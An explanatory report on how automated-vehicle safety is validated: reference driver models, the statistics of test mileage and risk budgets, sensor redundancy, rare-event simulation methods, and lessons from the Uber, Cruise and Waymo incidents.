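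The real traffic was ordinary motorway driving, recorded by drones in Germany. These recordings are good for finding unnecessary braking, and Olleja and colleagues report some by the fuzzy model, which often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line. But ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so the recordings provide little evidence about how a model performs in one.

A third kind of test uses crash records. In *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, a master's thesis from the same university department as the near-crash study, Solin (2025) ran both models on 48 reconstructed cut-in crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database. In 13 of them, the car that cut in started completely ahead and the following car ran into it. The fixed-delay model avoided five of these 13 crashes. The fuzzy model avoided nine of 11, after Solin excluded two in which it braked too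 early.

Early braking is a problem for any replay of a crash. If a simulated car slows by 1 m/s ten seconds before the collision, it will be 10 metres further back when the collision would have happened, and may avoid it without responding to the cut-in. Solin therefore excluded results in which the model braked more than a second before the lane change began. Olleja and colleagues had no such rule, so some of the fuzzy model's success in the near-crashes may have come from braking for an earlier, unrelated movement.

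In the other 35 crashes, the cutting-in car was usually beside the following car or hit its side. Neither model avoided any of these, because both respond only to a car that is ahead. Solin also simulated an idealised driver that braked at 1 *g* the instant the lane change began. It avoided all 13 frontal crashes and 26 of the other 35. No person could match this, because Solin identified the start of each lane change in hindsight. Still, the result shows that braking could physically have prevented many crashes that both models would class as unpreventable.

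The real drivers crashed in all of Solin's cases and in none of the near-crashes, so neither collection shows what a regulator would most like to know, which is the proportion of dangerous cut-ins in which a careful driver avoids a crash.

| Data | What the human driver did | What it can test in a driver model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday driving | Met no emergency | How often the model brakes unnecessarily |
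| Near-crashes | Escaped by a sudden manoeuvre | Whether the model crashes where people did not, and when it brakes |
| Crashes | Failed to escape | Which crashes the model would class as preventable |

A reference driver model needs to be tested on everyday driving, near-crashes and crashes, because a bad model can do well on some of them. A model that never braked would perform perfectly in everyday driving and avoid a collision in 14 of the 38 near-crashes. If a model braked for every movement in the next lane, it would do well in near-crashes and crashes, and the fault would show only in everyday driving.

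Researchers cannot easily make up for missing crash data by generating crashes from non-crash recordings. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis that includes the near-crash study, found that crashes generated this way can be less critical and less severe than real ones, so testing a safety system on them can give an inaccurate estimate of its benefit.

### What a faulty reference driver does to approval

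The two models' errors affect approval differently. If the reference driver is too slow, an automated car can meet the standard and still crash where ordinary people would not. If it is too cautious, a crash that no human could have prevented may be classed as preventable. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly towards a car in the next lane, stays in its own lane for a second or two, then suddenly cuts in. A model that braked for the drift would already be further back when the other car cut in, whereas a careful human driver would have ignored the drift and might not avoid a crash.

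If a standard is so demanding that the automated car must be safer than a person, a manufacturer might meet it by making the car brake for small drifts as well. This would annoy the occupants and surprise drivers behind. Olleja and colleagues therefore want regulators to validate the timing of a reference driver's braking as well as its crashes.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a different reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), for its robotaxis. NIEON represents a sober, rested driver who is always watching the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, because every driver looks away at times.

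NIEON has no fixed reaction time. People respond faster when a situation is more urgent. In published experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars explained 88% of the variation. It is also often unclear when to start measuring reaction time. If a car approaches a junction without slowing down, a driver with right of way can see it for several seconds before it becomes a threat.

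Waymo's NIEON model measures response time from the first surprise. The modeled driver expects the other car to give way, and each moment in which that car fails to slow down is evidence against that expectation. When enough evidence has built up, the driver brakes or swerves. Evidence builds faster when the other car moves abruptly, so NIEON would tend to respond sooner in a fast cut-in, whereas the fixed-delay model always takes 1.15 seconds.

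The researchers fitted the response times to crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 in which the drivers were unimpaired and watching the road. Annotators followed written guidelines to mark when the surprising behaviour began in each recording. This makes the method usable on ordinary dashcam footage, but the result depends partly on the annotators' judgement. SHRP2 also has the bias described above, since drivers who slowed down early rarely appear among its near-crashes. NIEON's response times may therefore be those of attentive drivers who had already let a situation become urgent.

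### How NIEON sets a pass mark

Kusano and colleagues test how the Waymo car responds when another road user does something surprising. They group the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and compare the car's collisions and serious injury risk with NIEON's in each group. The car has to do about as well as NIEON or better in every group, because an overall score could hide poor results in a small group, such as conflicts with cyclists.

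Waymo does not require its car to outperform NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. NIEON simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever turned out best, whereas a human driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they happen on the road, so the results do not estimate the car's crash rate.

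Kusano and colleagues cite simulations of real fatal collisions as evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard. When NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) reports that the company's own system did even better in simulated fatal crashes.

These results show that NIEON outperforms the drivers who were in those collisions, some of whom were probably distracted or impaired, but not that it brakes when a real attentive driver would. Waymo also built the model, chose how to apply it and used it to assess its own cars, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON's approach for future reference drivers, but they did not run NIEON on their 38 near-crashes. A new test should use events that Waymo did not use to fit the model, preferably recorded outside SHRP2.

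### Proposed changes since 2025

Most recent proposals try to make reference drivers more sensitive to urgency. Olleja's thesis recommends recognising a lane change from the other car's sideways speed as well as its position. The fixed-delay model could then ignore a slow drift and still respond early to an abrupt move. Olleja and colleagues suggest giving the fuzzy model a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car enters the lane, so that the model does not brake for a possible collision several seconds away. Either change would need testing on all three kinds of data. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies ideas similar to NIEON's to human collision avoidance, and its code is public.

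Researchers have also found new uses for the fuzzy model. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used it in a test campaign to grade preventable cut-ins by difficulty, so that testers can choose a small but varied set. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) used it to represent the driver behind when judging whether driver-assistance systems had changed lane safely in live traffic. If the model brakes earlier than real drivers do, a lane change may pass as safe when a real driver would have struggled to avoid a crash. The same error that makes the model too strict for approving an automated car could therefore make it too lenient for judging lane changes.

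A more ambitious proposal is to replace written rules with a model learned from a large collection of human driving. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that rule-based reference drivers can handle only one to three interacting road users and don't account for how smoothly and predictably a car drives. A learned driver could cover busier scenes and be used to assess both safety and ride quality. But most human driving is uneventful, so even a large collection may contain few emergencies. A model could therefore imitate everyday driving well without learning how a careful person responds to a sudden cut-in.

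## How can a risk estimate be supported when accidents are rare?

Reference driver models are hard to check because recorded driving contains few emergencies. Estimates of death and injury are even harder to check because most emergencies cause neither. The obvious way to get evidence is to drive the finished car long enough to see how often it crashes.

### The arithmetic of test driving

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatality in every mile. The chance that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The 95% upper bound is therefore

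$$p_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applies this kind of calculation to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a safe car could easily fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure the fatality rate to within 20%, a fleet with human-level safety would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test for injuries would take about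 4 million injury-free miles.

If someone dies partway through the test, the testers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because this gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). A test that allowed for one death from the start would need 435 million miles.

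Bayesian statistics can shorten the required distance by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the engineers believed before the test. With a flat prior, the distance is still 275 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces it to 176 million, although no additional evidence about the car supports the reduction. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to count evidence from earlier vehicles.

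The miles are also evidence only for the version of the car that drove them. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data to test new software, but not to test a new or repositioned camera, which would have recorded different data. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce the required test distance and found none that could fully replace road testing. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to gauge these cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

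### BMW's risk budget

Engineers can get more from limited data by estimating the risk of each dangerous situation separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The published numbers only illustrate the method and don't show how safe the car is.

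The framework first sets a risk limit for each level of injury. The car must cause fewer such injuries per hour than human drivers do, with a safety margin. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so the limit before the margin is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Engineers then list hazard scenarios and estimate the risk from each one. For a short-lived scenario, the calculation is

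$$\text{injury rate} = \text{scenario rate} \times P(\text{dangerous response}) \times P(\text{collision}) \times P(\text{injury})$$

where each probability assumes that the event before it has happened. The answer determines what the engineers do next:

- A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is only 0.4% of the limit, so the engineers accept it.
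- For automatic lane changes, the failure rate would have to be unrealistically low for the planned sensors. The engineers drop the feature.
- A vehicle stands partly in the car's lane once every 50 hours. Without a response the car would always hit it, and one collision in ten would be fatal. If the engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, the car may fail to respond in at most one encounter in two million.

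BMW's estimation method would require about two million encounters without a failure to show such a low failure rate directly, which is far too many to collect on the road or stage on a test track. The engineers therefore divide the job between redundant components and test each one.

### Three sensors and a vote

Werling and colleagues illustrate the saving with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the sensors detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two.

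A sensor that has never failed may still fail, so the estimate adds one failure and two encounters to the record. This is the average of the possible failure rates, starting from a flat prior:

$$p = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{encounters} + 2}$$

The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

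To get the same estimate by testing the whole system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. The estimate is an average, not an upper bound, and would be about six times higher if each sensor's failure rate were at its own 95% upper bound.

As with Mobileye's redundant sensing, almost all of the saving depends on independent failures. Suppose thick spray blinds the camera and lidar together in one encounter in 10,000. The radar cannot win the vote alone, so the failure probability becomes

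$$10^{-4} + (1 - 10^{-4}) \times 1.1 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is ten times as high as before, and the 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including none in which both sensors were blinded. Engineers would need about 300,000 encounters to show with 95% confidence that such shared failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters. Relying on counting alone would therefore require testing on the scale that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

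### Looking for shared causes

Engineers therefore look for the conditions that could cause shared failures. In BMW's framework, specialists list every factor that might affect each sensor, then test these factors on a track at high and low values. For a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the factors might be its position, its angle, the speed of the automated car and the amount of rain.

Experiments that change one condition at a time can miss an important effect. Werling and colleagues showed this with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. The angle of the other vehicle affected the detection distance only when the automated car was travelling fast. The analysis found no effect in 100 experiments that changed one condition at a time, because the angle varied only at low speed. The effect did appear in the results of 96 experiments that covered all 16 combinations of the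 four conditions six times each. BMW's engineers keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors.

Once engineers know a shared cause of sensor failures, they can estimate the failure rates with and without it. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1% of stationary objects and no moving ones, and a tenth of all objects are stationary. Each sensor then misses 0.1% of objects on average. If engineers use that average and assume independence, they calculate that at least two sensors will miss the same object in about three cases per million. If they treat stationary objects separately, they get 0.1 × 3 × 0.01², or about three cases per 100,000.

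Another test is to examine the errors that remain after the model accounts for all the known conditions. If the lidar and radar both detect objects later than predicted in the same experiments, a condition the model omits may be affecting both. Engineers can look for the cause or include the correlation in the model.

This works well for small errors, which occur in every experiment, but complete failures are so rare that there may be no pairs to analyse. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model that allows sensor failures to be correlated, but engineers still have to supply the strength of the correlation. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that this strength is hard to estimate from rare failures. BMW's engineers therefore also try to make shared failures less likely by using different types of sensor and training their software on separate data.

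### From late braking to injury

The next step is to calculate how often these errors lead to injury. BMW's stochastic simulation generates thousands of artificial encounters. For each one, it randomly selects the car's speed, the position and type of the other vehicle, the distance at which each sensor detects it, and the braking error. These values come from fitted probability distributions that include known dependencies, such as the sensors' tendency to detect the vehicle later at higher speeds.

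The car brakes when the second sensor calls for it. If braking at a rate *a* starts at a distance *d* from the obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v* hits it at

$$v_{\text{crash}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

Braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h, the car needs 19.8 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s.

An injury-risk model converts this speed into a probability of injury. It is usually a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, which researchers fit to accident records. The input is the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during the collision, which depends on the masses of both vehicles:

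$$\Delta v_{\text{car}} = v_{\text{crash}} \times \frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{car}} + m_{\text{other}}}$$

An 1,800 kg car travelling at 10 m/s slows by 4 m/s if it hits a stationary 1,200 kg car, and by 9.1 m/s if it hits a stationary 18,000 kg lorry. The simulation calculates the probability of injury in each vehicle and combines the two probabilities.

In the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave an estimated probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The 95% margin of error was about 20%, but it includes only the simulation's random variation. Simulating more encounters would narrow that margin, but it would not correct a wrong injury curve or add a shared cause missing from the simulation.

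Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that contribute most to the risk. In this example, the main one was the car's own speed, and more accurate braking control would have made little difference. The engineers did not want to lower the system's top speed, because drivers could then use it much less often. Fleet data showed that vehicles were blocking the lane because of congestion in the next one, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could travel than the traffic beside it. They chose a limit that kept the total risk within the budget.

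BMW continues to check its assumptions after release. A team monitors the fleet around the clock and analyses every case in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected cases cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the fleet is operating within expected norms, but give no figures.

### Making rare failures common in a simulation

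BMW can simulate millions of encounters because its model reduces each one to a few equations. Running the car's actual software in every encounter is much slower, so engineers need methods that find failures sooner. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two require a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each sensor error or surprising action by another road user.

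The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing disturbances at random and counting the failures. *Safe Start* (2026) points out that for a very rare failure, the most likely estimate is zero. If a failure happens once in a million runs, engineers need about 100 million runs to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous disturbances more common, then corrects for having done so. Suppose one driver in 10,000 brakes very hard after cutting in, and a car collides only in those cases. Engineers simulate 1,000 cut-ins and make the other driver brake hard in half of them. Each of those runs gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated probability:

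$$w = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} = 0.0002$$

If 50 runs end in a collision, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary random sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 collisions. According to *Safe Start*, in favourable cases the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically as failures become rarer.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered simulation leaves out one of the ways the car can fail. Suppose the car also loses track of the other vehicle in one cut-in in 20,000, and half of those cases end in a collision. That adds 2.5 collisions per 100,000 cut-ins, so the true probability is 3.5 times the estimate. If the 1,000 runs include no such case, the estimate's margin of error will still be misleadingly small. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes this weakness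 and uses a learned model to help the search reach separate groups of failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses simulations with many uncertain quantities and tests its method on an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system.

Researchers can check a method for estimating the probability of rare failures by using it on failures whose probability is already known from another source. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The test used language models, so it provides little evidence about vehicle simulators, but researchers could test vehicle methods in the same way.

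### What stress testing found in a truck

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A learning program adds disturbances to a simulation and earns a higher score for causing a collision or coming close to one, and for using more probable disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program distorted the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

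Another method, diffusion-based sampling, trains a model to generate disturbances, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the test.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
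| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% is the success rate of a program designed to cause collisions, so it does not mean that the truck usually crashes when a vehicle cuts in. Only the random runs are direct evidence of how often the truck fails. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate in this scenario is below 0.15% if the disturbance model is right.

Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but they mostly followed a similar pattern and required much less probable errors. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more likely failures. Of its nine collisions, Warner and colleagues classed five as planner failures. Avoiding the other four would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of.

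Warner and colleagues based their disturbance model on the largest errors that a safety requirement might allow, not on measurements of real sensors. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the modeled one. But the model treats the error at each moment as independent of the one before. Real sensors can misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds, and the model would assign such a run of errors an extremely low probability even if it were common. The researchers have also not yet tested whether the failures occur outside the simulator.

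A search like this can make the truck safer even though it gives no failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares random and targeted tests by their chance of exposing a fault that engineers can then fix. Suppose a fault causes one failure in 100,000 ordinary scenarios. A thousand random scenarios have a 1% chance of exposing it. If each targeted test has a 1% chance of exposing it, 300 of them have a 95% chance. To estimate the remaining risk, engineers still need to know how the truck performs in scenarios drawn at random from its normal operation.

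### Comparing predicted and observed frequencies

All these estimates depend on the probabilities in the risk model. To check these probabilities, engineers need held-out data, meaning recordings that were not used to build the model or the car. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to these recordings so that the data cannot influence the design, even indirectly.

Suppose a model estimates a one in 1,000 chance that the other driver will brake hard in each of 20,000 held-out cut-ins. It therefore predicts 20 cases of hard braking. If the model is right, the actual number will usually be between 12 and 29, so 40 cases would be strong evidence against it.

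A correct total can hide a dangerous mistake, as can the average error of a process model. Suppose half the cut-ins were on wet roads and the model predicted ten cases of hard braking on wet roads and ten on dry. If there were actually 18 on wet roads and two on dry, the total would be correct, but the model would underestimate the risk on wet roads by almost half. Checking wet and dry roads separately would reveal this, but each check would have less data.

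There are usually no observed deaths to compare with the model's prediction. If the model predicts one death in a billion cut-ins, the expected number in this sample is 0.00002. Seeing no deaths is consistent with that prediction, but it would be just as unsurprising if the true risk were a thousand times higher.

When accidents are rare, engineers can measure the more frequent steps that lead to them. Betschinske and colleagues give the example of unnecessary emergency braking, which happens when the system predicts a collision that would not have occurred and brakes in response. Only some false predictions lead to braking, so engineers can measure the rate of false predictions with less driving. They then multiply that rate by the share that lead to braking to estimate the rate of unnecessary braking. If each of the two figures has an upper bound with 97.5% confidence, the product of the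 bounds is an upper bound on the braking rate with at least 95% confidence. However, the share that lead to braking often has to come from an older vehicle's recordings, and it may be wrong for a car with new sensors.

### Injury curves and missing crashes

Engineers can validate an injury-risk curve by applying it to crashes that were not used to fit it and comparing the predicted and recorded injuries at different speeds. The comparison depends on which crashes are in the records. People are less likely to report a crash if nobody was hurt, so a curve based on reported crashes may overestimate the risk of injury.

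Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest how much underreporting could inflate the ratio of injuries to crashes. US drivers had 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 41 injuries for every 100 crashes. Estimates that include unreported cases are 382 crashes and 103 injuries, or 27 injuries for every 100 crashes. Missing reports also make human drivers seem safer than they are. Both errors would make an automated car look worse than it should in a comparison with human drivers.

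An injury risk curve that is accurate on average can also be inaccurate for the collisions an automated car is likely to have. Werling and colleagues note that sensors may have trouble tracking a truck because of its length, and hitting a truck can cause worse injuries. If engineers multiply the average chance of a collision by the average chance of injury, they will underestimate the risk of injury from hitting trucks. They have to calculate that risk separately and check the curve against truck collisions, for which there are fewer records.

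### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting them does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Researchers can estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study floods and storms. They measure how close each near miss came to a crash, fit a curve to the most serious cases, and extend the curve to the point of collision.

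*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this with time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash. Suppose researchers record every event in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. The generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, gives the share of these events that become crashes:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1 + \frac{1.5\,\xi}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

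The scale σ describes how widely the times are spread below the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the most extreme cases die out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−1.5/σ). With σ at 0.3 seconds, a small change in ξ has a large effect:

| Shape ξ | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.09, so the data could hardly distinguish these three answers. With 1,000, it would be about 0.03, small enough to separate them fairly well.

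Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which this method gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a test that waits for crashes. But the results depended heavily on the measure of danger, and there is no accepted rule for choosing one. A 2025 study described in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* applied extreme value models to automated vehicles' sensor data from six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Its time-to-collision measure accounted for sideways as well as forward movement, so the study could include more kinds of conflict.

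Selecting near misses by hard braking leaves out drivers who responded early or escaped by luck. Even a complete collection can mislead if crashes have different causes from near misses. Suppose an automated car brakes late for cut-ins but always stops in time, while its perception system occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry. Almost all the near misses would come from cut-ins, and a curve fitted to them would describe how close cut-ins come to a crash. However many cut-ins were recorded, the curve could not be used to estimate how often the car will fail to detect a lorry and hit it at full speed.

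## What have accidents and fleet operation shown about safety models?

Near misses can be a poor guide to the failures that injure someone. Accident investigations examine those failures directly, by following a car's logs from the first sensor reading to the impact. Investigators have published detailed timelines of two crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise robotaxi.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

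On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

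| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
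| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded those positions, so it had no speed for the object and treated it as stationary. If the class stayed the same for long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road, and the designers had not accounted for jaywalkers.

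The car had more than enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was 74 metres away, travelling at 20 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

The software did detect the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a safety rule delayed its response. If avoiding a collision would take more braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It expected the operator to step in, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.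 In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would have prevented the collision or greatly reduced the impact speed. But if braking had built up only as fast as the software allowed, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

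The inputs, the process model and the safety rule all failed. The rule also depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where there was a mobile phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber could have checked whether its operators were attentive by reviewing recordings from the cameras facing them in its test cars.

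Engineers could have exposed the prediction fault by changing the class label partway through recordings of people crossing roads and checking whether the predicted path still crossed the road. Ordinary test driving had not led Uber to correct the fault, although the fleet had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

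After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, kept the movement history of reclassified objects and allowed maximum braking to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is evidence that Uber fixed this sequence of errors, but testing the new design would require different sequences.

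### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws different safety lessons from the same material.

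The woman had crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way.

The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would just have avoided contact, but the software didn't send the command until half a second later. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before she landed in the lane. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had enough time to stop.

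The decision to pull over came from a series of steps:

1. The collision detection system registered an impact and used the last tracked position of the object to work out where on the car it had happened.
2. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could see only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car.
3. For a side impact, the software chose a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
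4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map meant that the software did not accept the location.
5. The car moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping, before a remote assistant could connect.

The vehicle might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the trapped woman caused a wheel to slip, and the mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a separate fault response. This check worked because it did not depend on the perception system, although it was not designed to detect pedestrians.

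Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the crash. The car did what its designers had specified, so the failure was in validation. The fallback was based on the assumptions that the person was at the last tracked position and that moving out of traffic would then reduce the risk. A monitor using the approach of Wan and colleagues would permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor data. It would have kept the car where it was, because a person who had just disappeared in front of the car might be underneath it.

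In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, because its cars might pull over after a collision when they should stay still. Engineers could have tested for this behavior with a dummy at low speed, or in simulation by deleting a pedestrian's track just before impact and checking that the car stayed still.

### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Fleet records can also expose a fault before anyone is hurt. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour that led to the school-bus recall. By 17 November they had updated every affected car.

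By January 2026, Waymo's cars had improperly passed school buses at least two dozen times in Austin, Texas, including at least four times after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

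At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The fault was in the input, and a rule that keeps the car stationary for active signals cannot work if the car accepts a false report that there are none. Engineers could test for this by sending the car wrong answers and checking whether it can use its own camera data to override them.

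Similar failures occurred at construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the first is a fault in the safety rule itself, because failing to recognise the zone is a fault in the rule's inputs.

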